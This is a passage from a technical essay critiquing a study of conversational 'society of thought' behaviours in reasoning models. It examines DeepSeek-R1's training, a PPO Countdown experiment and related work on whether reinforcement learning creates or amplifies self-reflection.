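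The supplement's text reports a total advantage of 0.26. It attributes 0.07 of this to conversational behaviours and social roles, and another 0.01 to the same behaviours acting through verification, backtracking and the other cognitive behaviours. The path through cognitive behaviours alone contributes about zero. The direct effect, which covers everything the model didn't measure, is 0.06.

These parts add up to 0.14, not 0.26. A likely explanation is in the full table of estimates, which lists the direct effect as 0.253. The other parts, when calculated from the table, match the text. With the larger direct effect, the total is about 0.33, which is still not 0.26, so at least one more number must be wrong or come from a different version of the analysis.

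The table's figure for the direct effect, 0.253, is probably the right one. According to a figure caption in the paper, social behaviours explain more than 20% of the accuracy advantage. With a direct effect of 0.253 their share is about 24%. With 0.06 it would be 57%, which is unlikely to have been described as "more than 20%". If 0.253 is right, about three quarters of the advantage is unrelated to any behaviour the study counted. It could come from better arithmetic, better recall or anything else that training improved.

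The table also shows which behaviours make up the social share. Giving is absent below because its coefficient rounds to zero.

| Behaviour or role | Extra instances per trace | Change in accuracy per instance | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive roles | 4.0 | +0.020 | +0.080 |
| Question and answering | 4.0 | +0.009 | +0.036 |
| Asking | 3.3 | +0.001 (not significant) | +0.003 |
| Reconciliation | 1.7 | +0.001 (not significant) | +0.002 |
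| Negative roles | 9.2 | −0.001 (not significant) | −0.009 |
| Conflict of perspectives | 2.8 | −0.006 | −0.017 |
| Perspective shift | 3.3 | −0.006 | −0.020 |

Positive roles alone contribute more than the net social effect of 0.07, and about nine tenths of the positive roles in the reasoning models' traces are simple agreement. Perspective shifts and conflict, the two behaviours closest to debate, are associated with slightly lower accuracy. If the coefficients were causal, they would imply that more agreement and less debate would improve accuracy. This analysis therefore doesn't support the claim that internal debate explains the advantage.

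That reading would be a mistake, because the order of events is probably reversed. A model that has just found a solution is likely to write "Yes, that works", while one that hasn't will keep trying new approaches and rejecting the results. Agreement would then be a sign of success, and conflict would be a sign of difficulty even if it was helping. Backtracking also has a small negative coefficient here (−0.003), although Gandhi and colleagues count it among the behaviours that help models improve. Longer traces are also less often correct, other things being equal.

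The overlap between the measures also makes the individual coefficients hard to interpret, because the regression divides any link with accuracy among several scores for the same sentence. The analysis can't show whether debate helps or harms reasoning.

The path analysis is also inconsistent with the earlier regressions. It includes length only in the equation for accuracy, so the extra instances in the table are close to the raw differences between the two groups of models. It therefore attributes all of the additional conflict to training, including the part that disappeared for R1 in the regressions that adjusted for length.

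### How DeepSeek trained R1

Even a perfect comparison of R1 with V3 would not isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because R1 also went through a good deal of fine-tuning on written examples. The study's description of R1 as derived from the base model "through reinforcement learning" leaves this out.

DeepSeek began with several thousand such examples, which it calls cold-start data. To make them, it had R1-Zero attempt each problem several times and kept the attempts that were readable and correct. Human annotators rewrote traces in what Guo and colleagues call "a more natural, human conversational style". A language model then produced more rewrites in the same style, and people checked them. DeepSeek fine-tuned the base model on the result before any reinforcement learning of R1 itself.

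DeepSeek trained R1 to reason in the first person mainly for commercial reasons, because users find this more engaging. R1-Zero tended to write "we" or avoid first-person pronouns, while R1 writes "I" more often. The DeepSeek-R1 paper warns against making too much of this, saying that "the observed vivid reasoning patterns primarily reflect DeepSeek-engineered heuristics".

Reinforcement learning came next, with rewards for correct answers and for keeping to one language. The language reward slightly lowered performance, but DeepSeek kept it because people preferred the result. This stage therefore shaped the style of the traces directly, as well as indirectly by rewarding accuracy.

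DeepSeek then used the resulting model to generate about 600,000 reasoning examples, keeping only correct ones and removing those that were hard to read. It added about 200,000 examples for other tasks, such as writing and translation, and for some of these it asked for a thinking process with "a conversational tone". As *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) points out, the fine-tuning on this collection started again from DeepSeek-V3-Base, not from the model that had just been through reinforcement learning. So the final R1 first learned to reason at length by imitating finished traces.

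The last round of reinforcement learning ran for 1,700 steps. It rewarded correct answers and, only in the final 400 steps, also used scores from models trained to predict what people find helpful and harmless.

One of the published examples used to fine-tune R1, a solution to a mathematics problem, includes "Hmm, okay, let me break this down", "Wait, that seems too simplified. Let me check my steps" and, after the check, "Yeah, that seems to check out". Under Kim and colleagues' definitions, the second remark would probably count as a conflict of perspectives and the third as an agreement. When R1 writes this way, it is imitating explicit examples that DeepSeek trained it on.

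The annotators may still have added less than this suggests. A conversational style can mean just relaxed wording, and changing "we" to "I" would if anything make a trace sound more like one person. R1-Zero's traces already contained checking and reconsideration, so the corrections may have come from reinforcement learning, and the annotators may have changed only their phrasing. But the judge relies heavily on phrasing, and *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* notes that the exact composition of the cold-start data is unknown, so nobody outside DeepSeek can say how much of R1's dialogue the rewriting introduced.

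The rewriting wasn't necessary for high accuracy. R1-Zero, which wasn't trained on the rewritten examples, scored 75.8% on the hardest GPQA questions, compared with 71.5% for R1. On a mathematics competition, R1-Zero scored 77.9% and R1 scored 79.8%.

DeepSeek also trained R1 to write a conversational trace and then a "clean and concise" solution with no colloquial language. V3's trace for the chemistry question, with its headings and numbered steps, looks much more like one of those solutions. To some extent, then, the comparison is between a conversational trace and text written in the style of a finished solution.

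### QwQ and the instruction-tuned partners

QwQ's results can't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, although its developers have emphasised that part of its training. According to *Compact Reasoning*, the first of QwQ's two stages of reinforcement learning rewarded correct final outcomes in mathematics and coding, with no partial credit for intermediate steps. But Qwen's *QwQ-32B* (2025) also lists supervised fine-tuning, and the reinforcement learning started from a cold-start checkpoint. Qwen hasn't disclosed the training data, so we can't check whether its cold-start examples resembled DeepSeek's. If they did, QwQ's large increase in conflict could have the same mixed origin as R1's style.

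DeepSeek trained V3, the instruction-tuned model, with supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so both models in the comparison had reinforcement learning. Kim and colleagues also used later versions of both, V3-0324 (March 2025) and R1-0528 (May 2025), while DeepSeek's account of the training stages covers the original models. The updated V3 came out after the original R1, and DeepSeek could have used R1's methods or output to improve it. That would make V3 more conversational and could account for some of the missing difference in conflict.

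Instruction tuning may also have made V3 less likely to reason this way. Guo and colleagues observe that the human-written answers used in fine-tuning often leave out reflection and verification, because people present solutions without false starts. A model trained on such answers could lose behaviours that its base model had.

To use invented numbers, suppose the base model wrote at least two objections in 30% of its traces, instruction tuning cut this to 10%, and R1's training left it at 30%. R1 would then lead by 20 percentage points even though its training had added nothing. Traces from DeepSeek-V3-Base would show whether something like this happened, but Kim and colleagues did not include either of the two base models among the six models they compared.

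## The reinforcement learning experiment with a reward for accuracy

None of the finished models can show what reinforcement learning does by itself, because their developers had also fine-tuned them on written examples. Kim and colleagues therefore trained a base model themselves, rewarding it for solving number puzzles, and had the judge count conversational behaviours as training went on. Because this model had no fine-tuning beforehand, the run is the study's most direct evidence on whether the behaviours arise spontaneously.

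### The training procedure

The researchers trained Qwen-2.5-3B, a base model with about 3 billion parameters and no instruction tuning, only on Countdown puzzles. Their prompt template gives the numbers 79, 17 and 60 and the task "create an equation that equals 36" (79 − 60 + 17 works). It also gives the rules, asks for the work and the answer in separate tags, and offers (1 + 2) / 3 as a sample answer.

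The model trained for 250 steps with a batch size of 128, and it wrote four attempts at each puzzle. If the batch size counts puzzles, as it normally does in the training software, Verl, the model made 512 attempts per step and 128,000 over the whole run. It sampled each token from its own unaltered probabilities, so its four attempts at a puzzle would usually differ. Each attempt could be up to 1,024 tokens long.

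The reward for an attempt was

R = 0.9 × accuracy + 0.1 × format

Accuracy is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Format is 1 if the response has at least one block of reasoning and one answer block containing a single equation, and 0 otherwise. A correct, well-formatted response therefore earns 1, and a wrong but well-formatted one earns 0.1. The reward has no term for length, but it penalises deliberating for too long, because a response that hits the length limit before giving an answer earns nothing.

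The authors used Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm for this kind of training. PPO trains a second network, the critic, to predict the reward from the puzzle and the text written so far. The advantage, A, is the actual reward minus the critic's prediction. PPO makes the tokens in an attempt more likely when A is positive and less likely when it is negative.

PPO also limits how much one step can change the model. For each token, let r be its new probability divided by its old one. The algorithm tries to increase the average of min(r × A, clip(r) × A), where clip(r) keeps r between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. With ε at 0.2, a common choice, raising the probability of a token in a successful attempt by more than 20% in one step doesn't increase this average any further. One lucky attempt therefore can't change the model much, but a token's probability can still grow quickly over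 many steps. A phrase that started at one use per 1,000 opportunities and grew by 20% per step would reach one in two after about 34 steps.

The experiment included a penalty, with a weight of 0.001, for drifting away from the base model's probabilities. This penalty weakly pulls the model towards what it would have written before training.

Every ten steps, the authors tested the current model on 1,024 puzzles kept out of training. They measured its accuracy, and Gemini counted the four conversational behaviours and the four cognitive behaviours in its traces.

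### One update in numbers

Suppose the model makes four attempts at a puzzle. All four have the right format, but only one is correct. The rewards are 1.0, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, and their average is 0.325. The algorithm makes the text of the correct attempt more likely because it scored 0.675 above the average, and makes the text of each wrong attempt less likely because it scored 0.225 below. The further a score is from the average, the larger the adjustment.

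This is a simplification, because PPO compares each attempt with the critic's prediction, not the average of the four. The prediction can also change partway through a trace. A good critic would raise its prediction when the model writes a promising sum, and that sum would receive more credit than the words around it. But the reward arrives only at the end, and the critic is still learning, so it can't precisely separate the useful words from the rest.

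In the simplified version, every token of the correct attempt gets the same credit, 0.675, whether it belongs to the correct sum or to a remark like "let's try another approach" three lines earlier. Such remarks can therefore become more common because they help the model find answers, or because they tend to appear alongside something else that does.

An invented example shows how easily a useless remark can spread. Suppose half of the model's attempts test six sums and succeed 40% of the time, and the other half test two sums and succeed 20% of the time. The phrase "let's try another approach" appears in 80% of the longer attempts and 20% of the shorter ones, but has no effect on success. Attempts containing the phrase will succeed 36% of the time, compared with 24% for the rest, so training would favour the phrase.

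Early in training, most puzzles lead to little or no update. If all four attempts are wrong but well formatted, each earns 0.1 and the simplified update does nothing. If all four are wrong and only one has the right format, the algorithm strengthens that one by 0.075, a ninth of the amount for the single correct answer in the example above. *a closer look at the societies of thought paper* puts the model's accuracy at only 6% at step 40. At that rate, if all puzzles were equally hard, only about a fifth of them would yield at least one correct attempt in four. In the first few dozen steps, the model probably learned mostly to use the tags and to write something that looks like an equation.

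### What changed over 250 steps

Accuracy on the held-out puzzles rose from near zero to about 58%. Among the conversational behaviours, question and answering grew first, followed by conflict of perspectives and perspective shifts, which rose closely together. Perspective shifts peaked at around step 160 and then declined, while reconciliation hardly grew.

Among the cognitive behaviours, verification rose the most, closely tracking the rise in question and answering. Backtracking rose after conflict of perspectives did. Subgoal setting and backward chaining rose modestly and then slowly fell.

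The overlap between the judge's definitions could explain much of why the two counts rise together. A model that learns to try a sum, work it out and compare it with the target will raise both counts, so the two curves would largely measure the same change.

Kim and colleagues smoothed the conversational curves with a moving average that gives the newest value one fifth of the weight and earlier values the rest. If they applied it to checkpoints taken every ten steps, a steady rise would appear about 40 steps late, and the true peak in perspective shifts probably came somewhat before step 160. The order in which the behaviours grew is more reliable than the timing, because the smoothing delays all the curves alike.

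The study attributes the decline in perspective shifts to the model becoming able to reach answers with fewer of them. That is plausible, and it fits a model that is simply getting better at arithmetic search and so needs fewer guesses. The length limit could also contribute, because an attempt that tries many approaches is more likely to reach the limit before finishing. Under either explanation, the model didn't need ever more perspective shifts to keep performing well.

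The researchers interpret the lack of growth in reconciliation as a sign that the approaches in a trace compete rather than combine into an effective ensemble. But Countdown offers little to reconcile, because a sum either hits the target or misses it, and there is rarely a compromise between two that miss. The finished reasoning models, which worked on a much wider range of problems, did show more reconciliation than their instruction-tuned counterparts. The pattern that grew in this run is therefore narrower than the one in DeepSeek-R1's traces, and consists mainly of trying approaches and rejecting them.

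The reported accuracy of 58% for PPO is slightly inconsistent with the final reward of 0.5665 given in the supplement. An accuracy of 58% would contribute 0.522 to the reward. A correct answer presumably has to be inside the answer tags to count, so at least 58% of responses should also have earned the format bonus, bringing the reward to at least 0.58. If every response was well formatted, a reward of 0.5665 corresponds to an accuracy of about 52%. The accuracy and reward figures may come from different sets of attempts, or the plotted curve may show reward rather than accuracy. Either way, the model went from solving almost none of the puzzles to solving more than half.

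The authors also trained the same base model with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the algorithm DeepSeek used for R1. GRPO has no critic and compares each attempt with the others at the same puzzle, much as in the worked example. The final reward was 0.5747, and the authors concluded that the choice of algorithm made no significant difference to performance. They report only the reward for this run, so we don't know whether the conversational behaviours grew under GRPO as well.

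The paper also reports no counts of conversational behaviours for the second model, Llama-3.2-3B, although the supplement describes checkpoint evaluations meant to show whether they emerge. The authors trained Llama on Countdown with the same reward and published accuracy curves for the base model and for versions first fine-tuned on dialogues or monologues. The results for a further task, detecting political misinformation, are also accuracy curves. *A closer look at the societies of thought paper* mentions that the authors "replicate the results" with Llama, but this applies to how fast the models learned. The evidence for a rise in conversational behaviours comes from Qwen-2.5-3B on one task.

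### The two printed traces

The paper prints one trace from step 40 and one from step 120 to illustrate the change. The authors describe the model's reasoning at step 40 as mechanical and report that "two distinctive simulated personas" have appeared by step 120. The table gives the judge's counts, summed over all the turns in each trace.

| | Step 40 | Step 120 |
|---|---|---|
| Puzzle | Make 29 from 53, 12, 64 and 28 | Make 14 from 3, 56, 66 and 44 |
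| Expressions the model listed | 10 | 8 |
| Expressions it compared with the target | 0 | 8 |
| Question and answering | 1 | 8 |
| Perspective shift | 0 | 9 |
| Conflict of perspectives | 0 | 8 |
| Reconciliation | 0 | 0 |
| Verification | 0 | 8 |
| Backtracking | 0 | 4 |
| Asking for information, an opinion or a suggestion | 0 | 0 |
| Perspectives | 1 | 2 |

At step 40, the model listed ten expressions without calculating any of them, and nine used numbers that aren't in the puzzle. It then settled on 53 − 12 − 3, which equals 38 and uses a 3 it didn't have. The expression 53 + 28 + 12 − 64 would have been correct and uses only addition and subtraction.

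At step 120, the model wrote out eight sums, using only the given numbers, and stated after each one that the result wasn't 14. This is a real improvement, and it also accounts for nearly all the conversational scores, because the judge's totals equal one answered question, one conflict of perspectives and one verification for each failed sum. The trace contains no question marks, and when the same judge applied Bales's categories, it found no requests for information, opinions or suggestions.

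The division into two personas has some basis, since a reader can easily hear two people in the text, but the two voices never argue. The judge attributed the sums to a "diligent calculator" and the comments between them to an evaluator who steps back to consider whether the puzzle has a solution. The evaluator's lines include "It seems like we need to rethink our approach" and "We are still not finding a solution". All eight conflicts of perspective fall within the calculator's turns, where the judge counted sums that missed their target as conflict.

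The comments didn't help the search much either. The model's second, fourth and sixth sums are rearrangements of one another and come to 37. The third, fifth and seventh all come to 163, although the trace gives the fifth as 164. The evaluator commented before each of the last four sums, but three of these repeat an earlier combination in a different order. The other one, which followed the calculator's own suggestion to "try using negative numbers", came to 31.

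None of the eight sums uses multiplication or division. The model couldn't have succeeded without them, because 3 is the only odd number in the puzzle, so adding or subtracting all four numbers always gives an odd result, and the target, 14, is even. Leaving numbers out doesn't help either. The evaluator concluded that the puzzle "might be impossible with the given numbers", but 44 − 3 × (66 − 56) = 14 solves it, and the model had written 66 − 56 in its first attempt. The printed trace breaks off after "Therefore, the answer is:".

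One failed trace doesn't show that such comments are useless on average. The authors chose it to illustrate a style of writing, and the model was still learning. But it's a weak illustration of their broader claim that the social organisation of thought "enables effective exploration of solution spaces". A second perspective would have helped here if it had suggested multiplying.

The two traces also come from different puzzles, and the later one is harder in that addition and subtraction alone can't solve it. A model that finds the answer on its first or second try has no reason to write "Again, no luck". Showing both checkpoints' attempts at the same puzzle would have made a fairer comparison.

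The authors take the word "we" in the later trace as a sign that the personas recognise "their collectivity". But "we" is the normal pronoun in written mathematics, even when there is only one author. One of the study's own examples of a monologue, from the data for its fine-tuning experiment, begins "To solve this problem, we need to use the relationship". The trace from step 120 also uses "I" in one of the evaluator's comments, so "we" doesn't clearly refer to a group.

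The personality scores are inconclusive. According to the main text, the trial-and-error thinker was high in openness and extraversion, and neuroticism marked the reflection on whether the puzzle had a solution. In the supplement, however, that thinker scores 2 out of 5 on openness and 1.5 on extraversion, and both voices score 2 on neuroticism, the same as the single voice at step 40. The two voices differ most clearly in openness, on which the evaluator scores 3.5.

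A count of how often two voices appeared across all 1,024 puzzles would be more informative than any one trace. The authors had a prompt for counting perspectives and used it on the finished models, but the training curves cover only behaviours. Only two examples therefore show personas appearing during training, which is far less evidence than there is for the rise in questions and conflicts.

### The result under each meaning of "spontaneous"

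If "spontaneous" means unrewarded, the experiment supports the claim well, because a model could earn the full reward by writing only one line of arithmetic between the reasoning tags.

The case for calling the behavior "unprompted" is nearly as good. The prompt did ask the model to show its work, and such an instruction can have a large effect. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model, OLMo-2, on prompts in which random tokens replaced the mathematical question. They kept an instruction to solve the problem and show the reasoning, and they assigned rewards at random. In the best of 32 runs, accuracy on real problems still rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, it stayed between 14.5% and 23% in every run. An instruction to reason can evidently bring out a good deal that a model has already learned. In Countdown,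 the instruction may have brought out the style of someone working through a puzzle aloud, but it hardly counts as a request for two personas.

The run can't show whether the behaviours were new. A low count at the start would show only that a behaviour was rare. Each evaluation has one trace for each of the 1,024 held-out puzzles, so a behaviour that occurs in one attempt in 1,000 has about a 36% chance of not appearing. In the first ten steps of training alone, the model would have made 5,120 attempts, and about five of them would have contained the behaviour. Reinforcement learning can therefore find and strengthen a behaviour that the evaluation missed.

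A low starting count may also mean that the untrained model often skipped the reasoning block or wrote very little in it, which gave it few chances to display any behaviour. In that case, its conversational scores would rise as it learned to use the block, whatever style it wrote in.

The starting accuracy is an equally poor measure of what the model could already do. Mao and colleagues compared two OLMo checkpoints that each solved 3.5% of a set of synthetic arithmetic problems. After the same training with rewards for correct answers, the best run from one checkpoint reached 8.5% and the best run from the other 55%. Models with the same near-zero accuracy can differ greatly in usable ability, so Qwen-2.5-3B's climb to 58% doesn't necessarily mean that it learned to reason from scratch. Direct evidence has to come from the base model's own writing, which other studies have examined.

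The authors go beyond all three meanings when they explain why the behaviours grew. The caption to their accuracy curves states that the base model catches up with a model fine-tuned on dialogues, and "does so by adopting conversational behaviours". *a closer look at the societies of thought paper* also concludes that dialogue emerges "because it's a useful problem-solving strategy". This is a causal claim, but the run shows only a correlation, since accuracy and several behaviours rose during the same 250 steps. Almost anything that training changes steadily will correlate with accuracy over that period, including the use of the tags.

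### The missing controls

Kim and colleagues report no repeated runs of this experiment. The shaded bands around their curves are 95% confidence intervals, but with a single run these can reflect only differences among the puzzles, not how much the curves would change if the authors retrained the model with different random choices.

That variation can be large. In one set of 16 runs by Mao and colleagues, again with random rewards, the best run took a model from 13.5% to 80.0%, while the average gain was only 4.5 percentage points. Rewards for correct answers should give steadier results, since they push every run in the same direction. A general rise in checking would probably appear again in repeated runs, because checking is so useful in Countdown. The finer details are less likely to recur, especially the order in which the behaviours grew and the decline in perspective shifts. Five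 or ten runs would show which of them do.

The authors also didn't adjust the training curves for trace length. They did adjust for it when they compared finished models, and *a closer look at the societies of thought paper* rightly lists this among the study's controls, but the control applies only to those regressions. Adjusting the training curves would help show whether the model's writing became more conversational or merely longer. Length alone can't explain the difference between the two printed traces, since the earlier one lists more expressions and has almost no conversational scores.

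Dividing the number of conflicts by the number of verifications would be more revealing. The trace from step 120 has exactly one conflict and one answered question per checked sum. If that ratio stayed about the same throughout training, the rise in conflict would only reflect more checking, but if conflicts grew faster than checks, something closer to argument would have developed. The study's existing counts are enough to calculate this.

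A run with random rewards would test whether the behaviours depend on correct answers at all. Such a run can still raise accuracy. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) describes a well-known case in which random rewards raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on a standard mathematics test by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for true rewards. Llama and OLMo2 models gained little or got worse, and the gains largely vanished on a newer test.

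Researchers still disagree about the cause. Some point to PPO-style clipping, which they say favours whatever a model already tends to write. For this model, that was reasoning in the style of computer code. Others point to test problems that were already in the model's training text, or to the strength of the starting model. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) holds that updates under clipped random rewards mainly change how varied the model's choices are, and don't use any information in the reward.

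Qwen-2.5-3B is a general model, not the mathematical one, so random rewards probably wouldn't teach it to solve 58% of Countdown puzzles. A control run with random rewards would instead test whether they make its writing more conversational. If questions and conflicts rose about as much as in the real run, their growth would be little evidence that they are useful. If they stayed flat, the reward for correct answers must be favouring either these behaviours or something that accompanies them. A run that rewarded only the format would also be useful, because it would show how much of the rise comes from learning to fill the reasoning block.

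A behaviour may not help even if its rise depends on the accuracy reward. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a set of practical lessons from reinforcement learning, describes models that learn to answer questions with a search tool. Without rewards that shape how they search, they issue far more queries than they need, many of them nearly identical, and their accuracy doesn't rise with the number of queries. The parallel with Countdown is loose, since accuracy there rose a great deal. But the trace from step 120 is somewhat repetitive too, with only four different combinations among its eight sums.

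The most direct test of whether conversational phrasing is useful would be a training run that suppresses it. Researchers could subtract a little reward for remarks such as "let's try another approach" or "it seems like we need to rethink", without penalising the arithmetic. The model could still write (66 − 56) + 44 − 3 = 51, note that 51 ≠ 14, and go on to the next sum. Slower learning would suggest that the wording helps, perhaps by making the model more likely to abandon a failing approach, while equally fast learning would suggest that it is a by-product of the search. The penalty would have to be narrow, because the judge scores a failed sum as a conflict of perspectives. Penalising everything the judge counts would also punish the model for checking its sums, and accuracy would probably fall for a reason unrelated to conversation.

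## Other studies on whether training creates or amplifies these behaviours

Several groups have examined what base models write before reinforcement learning, but they looked for signs of self-correction, such as words like "wait", explicit rechecking and abandoned approaches. None counted voices or conversational behaviours, so their results are direct evidence about the parts of a "society of thought" trace but only indirect evidence about the whole. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a direct replication of the rise in conversational behaviours that Kim and colleagues reported, or a paper devoted to disputing it.

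### R1-Zero and the "aha moment"

The best-known claim that reinforcement learning creates self-correction is DeepSeek's, about its model R1-Zero. DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3-Base without supervised fine-tuning, rewarding correct answers and correct tags equally. Training ran for 10,400 steps, with 32 questions per step and 16 attempts at each. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

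*DeepSeek-R1* shows part of a trace from the middle of this run. While solving an equation with nested square roots, the model stops, writes "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here" and goes back to the first step. The paper presents this as a sign that the model "autonomously develops advanced problem-solving strategies".

The evidence for the example is a count of ten "reflective" words, including "wait", "but", "mistake" and "check", chosen by three people. Their count rose five- to sevenfold during training. "Wait" was nearly absent at first, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000.

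The overall rise in reflective words is less impressive given how much longer the responses became. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared DeepSeek-V3-Base with the finished R1-Zero on 500 mathematics questions and found that the trained model's correct responses were about eight times as long. If DeepSeek counted words per response, reflective words may have become a smaller share of the text. This comparison is rough because the two research groups may have used different questions.

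The rise of "wait" from almost nothing is harder to explain by length alone. But at step 8,200 DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of an attempt, and it reports that responses became much longer at that point. Spikes in "wait" began at about the same time, so the higher limit may have contributed.

### Self-reflection before any reward

Liu and colleagues ran DeepSeek-V3-Base, which had no reinforcement learning, with R1-Zero's prompt template. The model wrote "Aha! I can use this" in one solution and "\*awkward silence\* Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again." in another, about Pascal's triangle. The stage direction suggests that the model had learned this style from dialogue or informal writing online, though one example isn't enough to establish that.

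For the systematic comparison, they sampled eight responses to each of the 500 questions and counted a question as showing self-reflection if at least one response did. They cross-checked a list of phrases such as "recheck" and "think again" against GPT-4o-mini's classifications because both methods made mistakes. The phrase list wrongly flagged an instruction to increase a number "and check again", which describes a procedure, and GPT-4o-mini wrongly flagged a plain search through multiples of 4. They left "wait" off the list because it produced too many false positives.

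Nearly all the base models tested, including DeepSeek-V3-Base, showed some self-reflection. Counting a behaviour as present if it appears in one response in eight is generous, but it is the right standard for testing whether the behaviour exists at all. R1-Zero reflected more often than its base model, so the "aha moment" looks like amplification. However, the test covered only self-reflection, not whether the base model could keep up an exchange between two voices.

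The researchers also tested whether reflection was associated with correct answers. They took questions on which R1-Zero had reflected at least once, sampled 100 responses to each, and compared those with and without reflection. On nearly half of the questions, the reflective responses were no more accurate. Reflection may still be useful, since a model that has already gone wrong has more reason to reconsider, but the result is evidence against treating every "let me re-evaluate" as a cause of success.

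Traces may also grow longer because of a bias in the training algorithm rather than deeper thought. GRPO, the algorithm DeepSeek used, divides each attempt's adjustment by the attempt's length. If a wrong answer earns a total penalty of 0.5, the penalty per token is 0.005 for a 100-token answer but only 0.0005 for a 1,000-token answer. Because long wrong answers are penalised less per token, training can lengthen them without any benefit. Liu and colleagues found the same flaw in several open-source versions of PPO, and their corrected algorithm stopped wrong answers from growing steadily longer. A model has more opportunities to write "wait" in a longer text, so part of the growth in reflective words could be a side effect of this bias.

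### The history of one word

The most detailed study of where such language comes from is *Inherited, Not Invented* (Kou, Hou and colleagues, October 2026), which counted the word "wait" in the output of 120 models and training checkpoints. The word is a reasonable choice for R1 in particular, because *From Emergence to Control* (2025) searched DeepSeek-R1's output for 17 expressions of self-reflection and found that "wait" made up about 97% of the matches.

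The table gives some of Kou and colleagues' results on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems.

| Model and training stage | Accuracy before and after | "Wait" per 1,000 tokens before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B: reinforcement learning on a base model | 10.8% → 91.4% | 0 → under 0.01 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B: reinforcement learning on a base model | 16.9% → 76.0% | under 0.01 → 0 |
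| General-Reasoner-Qwen3-4B: reinforcement learning on a base model | 71.2% → 79.0% | under 0.01 → 0.29 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B: fine-tuning on R1's output | 35.8% → 89.5% | under 0.01 → 3.25 |
| OLMo-3 7B: mid-training | 0.1% → 35.7% | 0.04 → 4.03 |
| OLMo-3 7B: reinforcement learning on the base model | 52.3% → 84.9% | 5.07 → 12.68 |

They examined 18 reinforcement learning runs that started from base models that didn't use the word "wait". Accuracy rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points, but in 17 of the runs the word's frequency stayed below 0.05 per 1,000 tokens. The trained Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B wrote it four times in about 2.4 million tokens. Other openers, such as "hmm" and "hold on", didn't replace it.

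Models picked up the word much more reliably from training text. Developers had fine-tuned 14 models on reasoning traces, starting from base models that didn't use the word, and 13 of the 14 began using it. OLMo-3, whose developers released checkpoints from every training stage, began using it during mid-training, a late part of base-model training that included reasoning traces. Reinforcement learning then more than doubled its frequency.

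General-Reasoner-Qwen3-4B, the one exception among the 18 runs, illustrates how far amplification can go. Its base model wrote "wait" once in 434,190 tokens. After reinforcement learning, the same amount of text would contain about 126, mostly genuine self-corrections such as "Wait, there's a discrepancy here". A smaller sample of the base model's output would probably have missed the word, so its use after training would have looked new.

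Many of the 18 runs used Qwen2.5 models, the same family as the small model in Kim and colleagues' experiment. These runs suggest that a model from this family can improve greatly without adopting the words that most readers read as an internal argument. That is compatible with the rise in conversational scores, because a model can object to its own working without saying "wait". For example, if it lists eight sums and notes that each misses the target, Kim and colleagues' judge can score eight conflicts of perspective even though Kou and colleagues' count stays at zero.

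The same distinction helps interpret two studies that report reflection emerging during training. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) applied reinforcement learning to ten base models and reports an "aha moment", meaning the appearance of behaviours such as verification, in small models outside the Qwen family. According to its abstract, longer responses didn't always come with more verification. Kou and colleagues found almost no "wait" in some models, including one from this project based on Mistral-Small-24B. Both findings can be right if the model learned to check more without using the word.

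*SRPO* (2025) counted words and phrases that signal rechecking, hesitation and exploration, such as "double check", "but" and "another way". It found little sign of reflection early in training and clear reflection and backtracking later. Training could have produced this pattern either by creating these behaviours or by amplifying ones that were already present but rare.

Kou and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 512 correct solutions whose sentences began with "Wait", which raised the word's frequency to 7.52 per 1,000 tokens. After 400 steps of reinforcement learning, the word didn't appear once in about 3 million tokens, while accuracy rose from 41.0% to 77.6%. Responses had also become much shorter, but the word disappeared in a control run with a higher length limit too. In this setting, using "Wait" evidently didn't help enough for reinforcement learning to preserve it.

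The word "wait" can mark a real mistake. In OLMo-3, the researchers inserted an arithmetic error into a partial solution and checked whether the model wrote "wait" within the next two sentences. It did so after 47.1% of the errors before reinforcement learning and 73.7% afterwards. The rate after error-free steps rose much less, from 19.9% to 25.4%. Reinforcement learning therefore made "wait" a better marker of mistakes as well as more frequent, which is a real change in behaviour even though the model already used the word.

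The study gives reason for caution about using an LLM judge to track training, because one judge's labels got the direction of change wrong. A panel of annotators labelled 60 sentences from OLMo-3's base model and its last checkpoint according to whether they revised earlier working. By the panel's labels, revisions rose from 1.3% to 15.9%. By the LLM judge's labels, they fell from 26.0% to 12.9%, because it labelled far too many of the base model's sentences as revisions. A second judge's labels showed a rise, as the panel's did.

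The faulty judge still had a kappa of 0.64 with the panel, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement, so respectable overall agreement can hide an error that changes during training. Kim and colleagues used a different judge and checked it against a human rater on 50 traces from their own run, so there's no specific reason to think their curves show the wrong trend. But their agreement figures don't rule this out, and separate figures for early and late checkpoints would be more reassuring.

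### Why Qwen improved more than Llama

A base model's starting habits affect what it learns, as well as what counts as new. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, the paper that defined the four cognitive behaviours, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B on Countdown, using essentially the same set-up that Kim and colleagues later adopted. Both models began with low accuracy, but Qwen reached about 60% and Llama about 30%.

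The researchers then looked at what the base models had written on Countdown before training. Qwen showed all four behaviours at substantially higher rates than Llama, including a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. Verification and backtracking were particularly common, so Qwen was already checking sums and abandoning failed approaches before it received any reward. These results are the closest thing to a baseline for the "society of thought" experiment, which used the same base model and puzzle. Given how the judge scores failed sums, the untrained model was probably also producing some conflicts of perspective.

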